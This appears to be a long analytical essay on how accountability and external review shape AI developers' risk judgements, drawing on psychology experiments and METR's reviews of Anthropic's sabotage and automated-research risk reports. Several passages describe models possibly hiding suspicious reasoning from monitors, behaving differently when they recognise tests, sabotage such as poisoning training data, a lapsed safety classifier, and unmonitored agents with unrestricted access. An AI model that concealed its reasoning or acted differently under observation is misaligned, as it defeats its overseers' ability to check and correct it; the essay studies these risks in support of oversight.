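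Accountability can make people usefully more cautious without improving their judgement. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with forecasters who must judge which countries are trying to acquire nuclear weapons. When evidence fits guilty and innocent countries equally well, accountability can't help forecasters tell them apart, but it can change how much evidence they want before raising the alarm. If they require less, they will miss fewer weapons programmes but make more false accusations. Similarly, if an AI developer's staff flag more models after a new review begins, they may have become better at spotting risks or just more cautious. To find out, the company would have to check whether they were also flagging more models that later turned out to be harmless.

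An author at Anthropic or OpenAI can leave a decision to others without seeming to avoid it, because others normally make it. A statement that the company can't rule something out is also easy to defend, but it can be honest. OpenAI's first warning about Astra was a statement of this kind, and a firm conclusion followed within a month.

A compromise is another answer that looks easy to defend. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had 372 students choose between products such as calculators, cars and beers. Some expected their choices to be confidential, while others expected classmates to evaluate their choices and perhaps ask for reasons. On average, students chose a product 17.5 percentage points more often when it was the middle option. Expecting to justify the choice added only 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant, although the same expectation had made a significant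 difference in a pilot study with 147 students.

Simonson found a clearer effect with decoys, options that are plainly worse than one of the alternatives but not the other. One beer cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and another cost $2.80 and was rated 75. A decoy costing $3.10, also rated 75, made the $2.80 beer look like good value. Among students who expected their choices to stay confidential, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy favoured it and 57% when a different decoy favoured the $1.90 beer. Among those who expected to justify their choices, the figures were 87% and 53%. Across the beers and cars, decoys shifted choices by an average of 17 percentage points more among students who expected to justify them.

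A risk report could contain a decoy without anyone intending it. Suppose executives have to choose between delaying a model and releasing it with monitoring. If the report's author adds a third option, releasing it without monitoring, the executives learn nothing new about the danger. But anyone who favours release can now point out that releasing with monitoring is clearly safer than releasing without it.

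The need to defend a report can also affect what goes into it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start running without human knowledge or permission. METR admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is a sensible way to avoid dilution, but it biases a report if flattering claims don't have to meet the same standard. METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies had influenced some of its decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

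### How much AI speeds up one's own work

Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires staff to judge how much AI is speeding up their work, and the company has surveyed them about it. METR's research suggests that people can badly misjudge such speedups.

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers still thought AI had saved them time, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

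The slowdown has probably ended. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

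METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much with AI, depending on the wording. Speed can overstate the benefit because AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small project.

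We can't tell from the survey how far these answers were from the truth, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. But METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR staff completed AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but treated these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

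Accountability could correct part of this error. METR thought some respondents might have given lower figures if they had spent longer on the question, and people who expect to justify an answer tend to take longer over it. The rest of the error resembles Kennedy's data-related biases, because workers can't observe how long the same work would have taken without AI. An author who expects hard questions might usefully give a wider range, but would still be guessing at that time.

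Feedback may help more than accountability does. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, and METR suspects that knowing about the 2025 result made them more realistic. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may have helped less with their work. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains instead of relying on workers' own estimates. But a manager at an AI developer who has told investors that AI is transforming the company's research may not be neutral either.

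### The wider record

The systematic review by Aleksovska and colleagues is more favourable to accountability than the experiments on dilution and decoys. In *Lessons for Public Administration from Five Decades of Experimental and Behavioral Research*, a conference summary of the review, they call accountability's effects on decisions and behaviour "primarily desirable" and suggest that scholars of public administration may have criticised it too much. In the review, they caution that the findings don't always carry over to public administration.

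The most common finding is that accountable people take longer to decide, according to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*. The extra time improves their judgement only if they use it well. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students made worse predictions because they gave more thought to irrelevant details, such as the tennis habits of the person they were judging.

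About 83% of the research that Aleksovska and colleagues reviewed took place in laboratories, and 73% used students, who consistently showed larger effects than professionals. Accountability will therefore probably help AI developers less than the experiments suggest, and may also do less harm. The review's search ended at 2016, so it does not include the failed replications from 2021 and 2023.

Other reviewers of the research put more weight on accountability's harmful effects. Hall and colleagues cite studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations. Tetlock and Mellers say it improved the calibration of people's probability estimates in some experiments, but they also list cases where it made people more susceptible to plausible but faulty arguments and more averse to ambiguity. Someone writing a risk assessment who dislikes ambiguity may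 prefer a benchmark's precise score to an expert's vague warning, even if the warning is more informative.

Any benefit of accountability may also fade. *Does accountability always work?* (Roddel, 2021) describes research at the University of Notre Dame on why people find it hard to keep suppressing a bias from one decision to the next. An AI developer's staff assess one model after another, often with the same reviewers, so their later reports may be less careful than their first.

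## Answering for the method or for the result

A reviewer can ask an author how they reached a judgement, or wait to see whether it was right. Suppose an author writes that a model can't help an amateur break into a bank's network. Under process accountability, the author has to explain which tests the staff ran and how hard they tried to make the model succeed. Under outcome accountability, if an amateur does break into a bank with the model's help, the author has to answer for the mistake even if the tests were carefully chosen.

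Psychologists have mostly recommended process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people judge other people's attitudes. Those who expected to explain their method gave more consistent judgements and better-calibrated probabilities than those who expected to answer for their accuracy. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but doesn't help with the swing. Process accountability is also arguably fairer, because a company that looks only at results will sometimes punish an author who judged a risk sensibly but was unlucky, and overlook one who was careless but lucky.

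### Simple and complex tasks

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) suggests that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. Students in the study learned to predict how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers, using features such as colour, shape and number of buttons. After each of 120 predictions, they saw the correct answer. Some expected to be interviewed about their strategy, while others expected to be evaluated only on their accuracy.

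In the simple version of the task, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity. Apart from some random variation, the formula in the first experiment was

popularity = 1 + 3A + 2B + C,

where A, B and C are each 1 if the phone has the favourable version of a feature and 0 if it doesn't. A phone with all three scored 7 and a phone with none scored 1. In the complex version, the effect of each feature depended on the others. Phones with all three or none scored 1, while a phone with only A scored 7.

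In two experiments, with 131 and 87 students, those who expected to explain their strategy predicted better than those who answered for accuracy in the simple task, but no better in the complex one. The gain was modest. In the second experiment, their typical error was 2.46 points on a scale from 0 to 10, against 2.73 for students who answered for accuracy, and the gain came from students who had scored lower on a test of abstract reasoning. De Langhe and colleagues think that having to explain a strategy makes people look for a separate rule for each feature, which works only if the features have separate effects.

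Every student in these experiments was accountable for something, so the results can't show whether explaining a strategy helped or answering for accuracy hurt. Hoffmann and colleagues included people who didn't have to explain anything, and found no benefit from explaining in either kind of task.

Judging the danger from an AI model is often like the complex task, because the factors interact. Skill at writing attack code matters more if the model can also reach the internet, and close monitoring may make the combination harmless. An author who rates each ability separately and adds up the ratings can easily explain the method to a reviewer but may get the wrong answer.

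### A ten-month forecasting tournament

These experiments were short, and the researchers knew the right answers. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) used a longer and less predictable task, a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. Over about ten months from August 2014, 1,850 people could forecast answers to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015.

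The researchers gave these forecasters 90 minutes of training and assigned them at random to three groups. The outcome group answered for accuracy alone. The process group received a monthly score based half on how useful other forecasters found members' written reasoning and half on signs of diligence, such as how often members updated their forecasts and how many links they included. Accuracy did not affect this score. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

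Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the answer that proved right and 0 for any other. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance scores

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens, and

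(0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125 if it doesn't.

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Forecasters can expect their best score if they state the probability they really believe.

The table gives the average score for each group's combined forecasts. The last column converts each score into the probability that a forecaster would have to put on the right answer to every yes-or-no question to get that score.

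| Group | Average Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| No accountability | 0.411 | 55% |

The figure for the group with no accountability is the least reliable. Chang and colleagues recruited that group separately, with fewer entry requirements, and warn that it was not well matched with the others. Its members also had no training and no feedback. The lack of training probably made little difference, because outcome-accountable forecasters without training did about as well as those with it. But people who never learn their results can't correct their mistakes, so the missing feedback could explain much of the gap.

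Random assignment makes the comparison between the other three groups more trustworthy. The outcome group was more accurate than the process group by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Among individual forecasters, the difference was even smaller and was not statistically significant on a second measure of accuracy.

The difference grew with time, however. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as the outcome group throughout. Chang and colleagues think people who answered for accuracy felt free to experiment and learned which methods worked, while the process group stayed closer to the recommended ones. Feedback may also have contributed. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, but the process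 group learned only what had happened and didn't get detailed scores until the end of the season.

Process accountability did help forecasters share what they knew. People outside the experiment read the forecasters' written explanations and could then change their own forecasts. They did so after 10.6% of readings of the process group's explanations, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group's and 8.2% for the outcome group's. Overall, 85% of these changes made a forecast more accurate, but the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation.

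This is a reason for AI developers to review results as well as methods. Authors who answer only for their methods may write reports that executives find convincing, yet learn less from their mistakes. The hybrid group's results suggest that a company could get most of both benefits by asking about methods and also scoring the accuracy of predictions. But the tournament was unusually good for learning, because it had more than 130 questions, all with clear answers. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold where people get less feedback.

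### Why catastrophes are hard to score

Suppose the true chance that an AI developer's models cause a catastrophe is 1% a year. One author says 1% and another says zero. In a year without a catastrophe, the first author scores 0.0002 and the second gets a perfect 0. There is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of ten such years in a row, after which the author who said zero has the better record. It would take about 160 years to have an 80% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe.

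Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the same problem with summer rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where a forecaster can look accurate by predicting no rain every day. They also list ways results can mislead even when everyone agrees on what happened. A warning can prevent the event it predicts. People still argue about whether the Y2K computer bug did so little damage because programmers had fixed it in time. Likewise, if an AI developer strengthens its safeguards after an alarming risk report and nothing goes wrong, the report's author may look like an alarmist. An author who wrongly predicted a disaster can also say that it has only been delayed.

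Supporters of outcome accountability reply that rough measures with known flaws are much better than none. This is hard to accept for catastrophes, because the measure would reward complacency for decades, but it is more convincing for smaller, frequent events.

### Forecasts that a developer could score

Before the staff run a test, an author could write down the probability that the model will pass it. Before a release, the author could estimate the chance that outsiders will get around a particular safeguard within 30 days. Once a model is finished, the author could predict how its successor will do on the same tests. In August, for example, OpenAI's staff could have recorded the probability that Astra would score above 90% on ExploitBench and learned the result within weeks.

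Thirty such forecasts would usually be enough to expose serious overconfidence. Suppose an author makes 30 forecasts, each with 90% confidence, and the company investigates if seven or more turn out wrong. If the author is right only 70% of the time, the company has an 84% chance of noticing. It would investigate a well-calibrated author by mistake less than 3% of the time. These figures assume that the forecasts are independent. One surprisingly capable model could make many of them wrong at once, so the 30 should cover several models.

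A good record on tests doesn't guarantee good judgement about catastrophes. Tetlock and Mellers note that people who forecast politics accurately in one context are only slightly more likely to do so in another. But an author who keeps underestimating what the next model can do has a bias that would matter in any risk report.

Anthropic has come close to asking for such forecasts. An early version of its policy called for a safety margin in its tests, to give warning before the company had scaled its models up sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. It couldn't predict the margin with confidence using its existing methods, so it had relied on rough predictions, and it wrote that quantitative ones might become necessary. Under the version of the policy that took effect that month, staff were to estimate informally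 how further scaling would affect the models' abilities and test results. The company could score such estimates if staff wrote them as probabilities. The current policy's list of contents for a risk report includes plans for monitoring risks, but no forecasts of what later models will do.

Anthropic does promise to grade itself publicly on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for reducing risk. In April 2026, it announced that it had met two of them. One was to launch ambitious research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. Such grades show outsiders whether the company is carrying out its plans, but they show very little about how well its staff judge danger.

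OpenAI already documents the conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. If the author added a probability and a date to each condition, someone could later check the forecasts.

Scoring also gives people a reason to manipulate their results. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services not yet received, at a cost to the company as a whole. An author who wants a good forecasting record could choose easy questions or argue afterwards that a near miss should count as a success. A developer could prevent much of this by having reviewers choose the questions and someone outside the author's team decide how they turned out.

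Authors may also take scoring as an insult. Tetlock and Mellers observe that people tend to demand outcome accountability from organisations they distrust, such as companies accused of discrimination or schools accused of poor teaching. A developer that introduced scores straight after an embarrassing mistake would probably signal distrust of its authors, so it would do better to introduce them when nothing has gone wrong.

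### Outside checks on procedure

Under its current policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this check. The third party can therefore report that Anthropic's experts drafted a risk report, collected feedback and sent everything to the right people, but it doesn't have to consider whether the risk report was correct.

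Anthropic's promise to reassess its decisions to use models internally comes closer to outcome accountability, but it covers only decisions made between risk reports. The company also does the reassessment itself, so the people who made a decision judge how it turned out, while outsiders check the method.

Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance illustrates what a procedural check can find. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late, though it thought the extra time had improved them. It had also run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that both breaches posed minimal risk. But only the missing techniques could have made a dangerous model look safe, and a checker who just counts breaches would miss that difference.

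From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors will find it much easier to check whether a developer followed its procedures than whether it was right about a rare danger, so they may concentrate on procedure unless asked to do more.

American intelligence agencies have faced the same difficulty. Tetlock and Mellers reproduce a 2007 list of eight official standards for analysts. Seven concern matters such as describing sources properly and arguing logically. The last is to make accurate judgements, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish and can be evaluated only in retrospect.

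Tetlock and Mellers report a worry that reviews of this kind can become "bureaucratic rituals and mutual backscratching". Analysts may also put effort into convincing superiors that they are rigorous, leaving less for the question itself. The tournament offers some indirect support for this worry. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. The methods may have worked best for people who chose them because they suited the question.

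The laboratory experiments probably understate this danger. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* points out that in most of them, participants didn't know what their evaluators regarded as a good method, so they had to think of one they could defend to anybody. A company with written procedures tells its authors what will satisfy a reviewer, so they can conform to the approved method as easily as to a reviewer's known opinion, even if the method is poor. Reviewers at an AI developer could make this harder by asking questions that no template covers, such as which test result the author found most surprising.

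Auditors could go further by choosing a few past judgements at random and giving the original evidence, without the verdict, to independent experts. If the experts reached a different conclusion, the company wouldn't have to wait for a disaster to learn that its judgement was open to question. The experts could share the author's mistakes, so agreement would prove less than disagreement. But an author who knew that others might redo the work would have a reason to get the answer right as well as to follow the procedure.

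## What reviews of Anthropic's risk reports changed

Anthropic's risk reports from 2025 and 2026 are the closest public evidence on how review affects judgement at an AI developer. Their authors knew that colleagues on the Alignment Stress-Testing team would criticise them, and after the first report they had good reason to expect METR to criticise them too. METR has published its objections, sometimes to two successive versions of the same text, so outsiders can see some of what the authors changed.

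Comparing drafts mostly measures the wrong effect. Suppose authors would make 40 mistakes if they expected nobody to check their work. Because they expect a review, they catch 15, and the reviewers then catch 10 of the remaining 25. Tetlock's prediction is about the 15 that the authors catch, but comparing drafts reveals only the 10 that the reviewers catch, because no draft exists with all 40. A short list of objections doesn't show that the authors were careful, because careless reviewers would also raise few objections.

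### The pilot report of 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and similar models sabotaging the organisations that use them was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report, and they wrote it partly to try out internal and external review.

In some ways the conditions suited pre-emptive self-criticism. The authors put their names to the report, knew that reviewers would read it, and cared more about a complete assessment than a fast one. But Anthropic had already released the models, and the authors probably had some idea of what METR thought, because a few METR staff had commented informally on early drafts.

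METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that ran from 20 August to late October. METR called an issue significant if it cast real doubt on a claim without affecting the main conclusion, and critical if it was likely to change that conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared.

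METR's most valuable contribution was probably a question about training. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied on this text as evidence that the model was not hiding dangerous plans. But if training penalises a model for what it writes there, it may learn to leave suspicious thoughts out. METR included this point in a checklist of assumptions it sent to Anthropic, which replied that the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

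Reviewers clearly corrected an error here, but the case offers little evidence that expecting review improves judgement. Anthropic's staff knew that outsiders would examine their answers, yet they got an important one wrong and corrected it only after METR pressed them on it. Self-criticism might not have helped, because the mistake was presumably about what had happened in training rather than the logic of the argument. As with the auditors in Kennedy's experiments, thinking harder would not have given the staff facts they lacked.

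Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with both review teams led them to substantially revise their account of the threats. This work also supported changes to training meant to make models' reasoning more honest and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues don't distinguish what the reviewers taught them from what they learned by writing, so some of this could be the effect Tetlock predicts.

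METR still had three significant objections at the end. It thought Opus 4 could have learned to act on bad motives without putting them into words. It also thought Anthropic had underestimated how much the model's behaviour in tests might depend on recognising that it was being tested. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the data used to train later models.

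Both METR and the internal reviewers doubted some of the arguments and evidence but endorsed the conclusion that the risk was very low. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be, because METR had read a draft of the internal review. The authors largely agreed with both reviews, though not with every concern, and thought more time might have settled some disagreements.

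### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, the day before METR officially began its review. METR's comments can't have shaped the first version, although Anthropic's expectation of them could have. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the version of 11 February, and a second review with the same title covers a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March.

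The table shows the number of objections METR made to this report and two other Anthropic texts. METR gave the figures for the pilot, and the other figures are counts of the objections it listed. It did not call any of them critical.

| Anthropic's text | Significant issues, before and after revision | Minor issues, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | 6 → 3 | 17 → 9 |
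| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | 8 → 6 | 15 → 9 |
| Automated research section of the February 2026 risk report | 5 → 4 | 4 → 3 |

Rewriting was enough to address most of the objections that disappeared in March. In February, for example, Anthropic had focused on dangerous goals that might arise from reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that such goals could also come from other stages of training. METR also objected that Anthropic had made some claims without giving its reasoning. Anthropic revised the report within a week of receiving METR's draft.

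Most of the remaining objections required new experiments, not just edits to the text. METR wanted to know how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a test and how this changed its behaviour. It also wanted Anthropic to measure how well the model could reason without writing its thoughts down, after training it to do this as well as possible.

One remaining objection would have been easy to address. The 2025 report listed the conditions under which its conclusion would hold, including that no other major developer used a Claude model on a large scale. If one did, the model might have more opportunities for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards. The February report left this condition out, and METR asked for it then and again in March. Anthropic may have disagreed with METR, but it had not simply overlooked the condition the second time.

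One rough test of whether authors anticipate criticism is whether they prepare for objections the same reviewer has already raised. By February 2026, Anthropic had known for months that METR thought a model's awareness of being tested could undermine the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that staff tried suppressing the model's internal signs of this awareness to see whether its behaviour changed. They may have done so partly because they expected the objection, but they also had good scientific reasons to run the experiment. METR still thought the analysis didn't go deep enough.

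Anthropic seems to have prepared less for another old objection. In 2025, METR complained that Anthropic didn't explain how difficult some kinds of sabotage would be. METR made a very similar complaint in February 2026 and dropped it only after the March revision. Rereading the earlier review might have prevented the second complaint.

The first version of the Opus 4.6 report drew 23 objections, the same number as the earlier version of the pilot, and more of them were significant. The authors may still have learned something, since Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4, which made its safety harder to show, and METR may have become a stricter reviewer. But authors who expect a review may also take less care if they assume the reviewers will find whatever they miss.

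Reviews can also correct errors that exaggerate danger. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

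METR agreed with both versions that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's staff also had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, then the threshold for automated AI research. The model did so well on most of the relevant automated tests that they could no longer be used to rule this out. The company therefore relied mainly on surveying 16 technical staff about whether, with better tools and supporting software, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

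Eleven respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. Several of them had given answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Elsewhere in the document, it gave the result as 0 of 16.

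METR had already written in its review of the sabotage report that this figure somewhat overstated the result. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, sent to Anthropic on 27 April, criticised the figure more strongly. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to make clear that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's tools.

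The mistake is small but informative, because Anthropic had other chances to catch it. The Alignment Stress-Testing team had criticised the capability assessment before the executives decided on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had also reviewed the risk report internally before METR did. In the system card, Anthropic said that none of the 16 thought the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future tools, but in the next paragraph it said that some thought the model already could with sufficiently powerful tools.

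Following up only with respondents who gave alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody puts pressure on them. Suppose four of 16 people really think a model could replace a researcher, and a quarter of each side misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people then say it could, three of them by mistake. Following up with those six corrects the three mistakes and lowers the count to three. That is closer than six to the true figure of four, but it misses the person who mistakenly gave a reassuring answer, so any remaining error makes the model look less capable.

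Also, only employees who said the model was close to replacing a researcher had to explain their answer to a colleague. Staff who take several such surveys may learn that they can avoid a conversation by giving a reassuring answer. Anthropic could prevent this by questioning everyone again, or a random selection.

METR thought people might feel more pressure to give low-risk answers in a conversation than in a survey. But after reading Anthropic's account of the follow-up conversations, METR had no reason to expect that they had put strong pressure on anyone. This is mild reassurance, because METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

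The survey's wording could also have influenced respondents. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and its introduction said the company would use the answers to help rule that level in or out. The most important question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Respondents could therefore guess what the survey's designers thought, and Tetlock would expect people to conform in that situation. METR considered this a minor problem and didn't object to telling people what the survey was for.

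METR regarded the answer options as a bigger problem. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Anthropic would still have got its result of 0 of 16 if all 16 had put the chance at 45%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage. It also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because software developers in its earlier trial had misjudged it.

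METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but not that Anthropic had shown this. In a summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the risk report. It agreed partly because of its own tests, and partly because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a whole field of research in the months since its release. Those months of use are good evidence that Anthropic was right, but they can't show that its judgement in February was sound.

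METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully replacing researchers. Progress could accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the research direction. Anthropic's threshold now covers a dramatic speed-up as well as the replacement of its researchers. METR's criticism may have contributed to this change, but the company's older policy already had a separate, higher threshold for dramatic acceleration.

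### What the August 2026 report disclosed

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". By August, the company had changed its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. As at OpenAI that summer, events seem to have changed the company's assessment more than reviewers did. The August report also covered newer, more capable models, so the February rating may have been right for the models of the time.

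The report also revealed a failure that review had missed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of Anthropic's classifiers had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. The classifier, a program that screens conversations with a model as they happen, was among the safeguards against the model helping people make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk in response.

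The dates show that Anthropic missed the gap in its February report. It published the August report on 14 August, so the eleven-month gap must have begun by mid-September 2025, about five months before the February report. In that report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its protections and rated this risk "very low but not negligible" too.

METR hadn't reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report, and said it lacked the relevant expertise in these areas and in cybersecurity. Even an expert could have read those sections carefully and missed the gap, because a description of a safeguard can be convincing when the safeguard isn't working. To find a fault like this, reviewers would have to send test requests through the live system or inspect its logs. Authors who think about how a critic would respond to their argument may also never check whether the classifier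 is switched on everywhere it should be.

Anthropic also disclosed a problem that had come up in the pilot. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists several failures that Anthropic described in August, including training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading. METR had pointed out this kind of pressure to the company in 2025, and Anthropic had corrected its report and said that it was changing its training. Correcting the report evidently did not stop the problem from coming up again. Thezvi also lists a case in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

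The structure of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the company had taken some of METR's criticism into account. The section on misalignment lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR had been saying this for almost a year. It is useful to answer an objection that a reviewer has already made twice, but doing so takes much less imagination than anticipating a new one.

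The same section includes a review of the risk assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Such a review lets authors get objections early with little effort. However, they could rerun it after each revision until the objections stopped, and a model that shares its developer's assumptions might not flag those assumptions.

### METR's reviews of the August report

METR published two reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) finished theirs, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report.

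The other review disagreed with Anthropic more seriously. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in February. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its earlier reviews, METR had mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions and criticised the reasons for them, but here it questioned a conclusion that could affect what the company's policy required.

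This came almost four months after the date in question, too late to affect how the company used the models in the meantime. METR reached this view after seeing a private version of the risk report and a lot of other confidential data. It may have disagreed because it had better evidence, because the models had come closer to the threshold, or because it felt freer to disagree.

### How independent METR is

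METR's access to Anthropic has varied a great deal, and so has Anthropic's control over what METR publishes.

| METR's work | What Anthropic provided | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, a draft internal review, written answers and interviews | Review before publication; no changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to over two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR rephrased one minor issue |
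| Automated research section, April 2026 | An internal review, the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups | Could redact or veto; no redactions |
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could redact or veto; no redactions |
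| Automated research section, November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive confidential data | Could redact non-public information |

METR knew that Anthropic would prefer a favourable review and could use its veto to stop an unfavourable one, and these conditions encourage conformity. METR said that in the pilot both sides understood Anthropic's check as a way to prevent leaks, and that the check did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. In 2026, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would probably have noticed if a review had never appeared. But reviewers can soften a criticism before anyone asks them to, and a record of redactions wouldn't show that.

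Anthropic had even more say over the wording in the September evaluation. METR (2026) drafted a summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for the company's system card.

In October, Anthropic agreed to stronger terms. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them equipment and workspace, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses.

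Anthropic can still withhold the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern, especially in a study of how to do AI research faster. Still, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and outsiders can't check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

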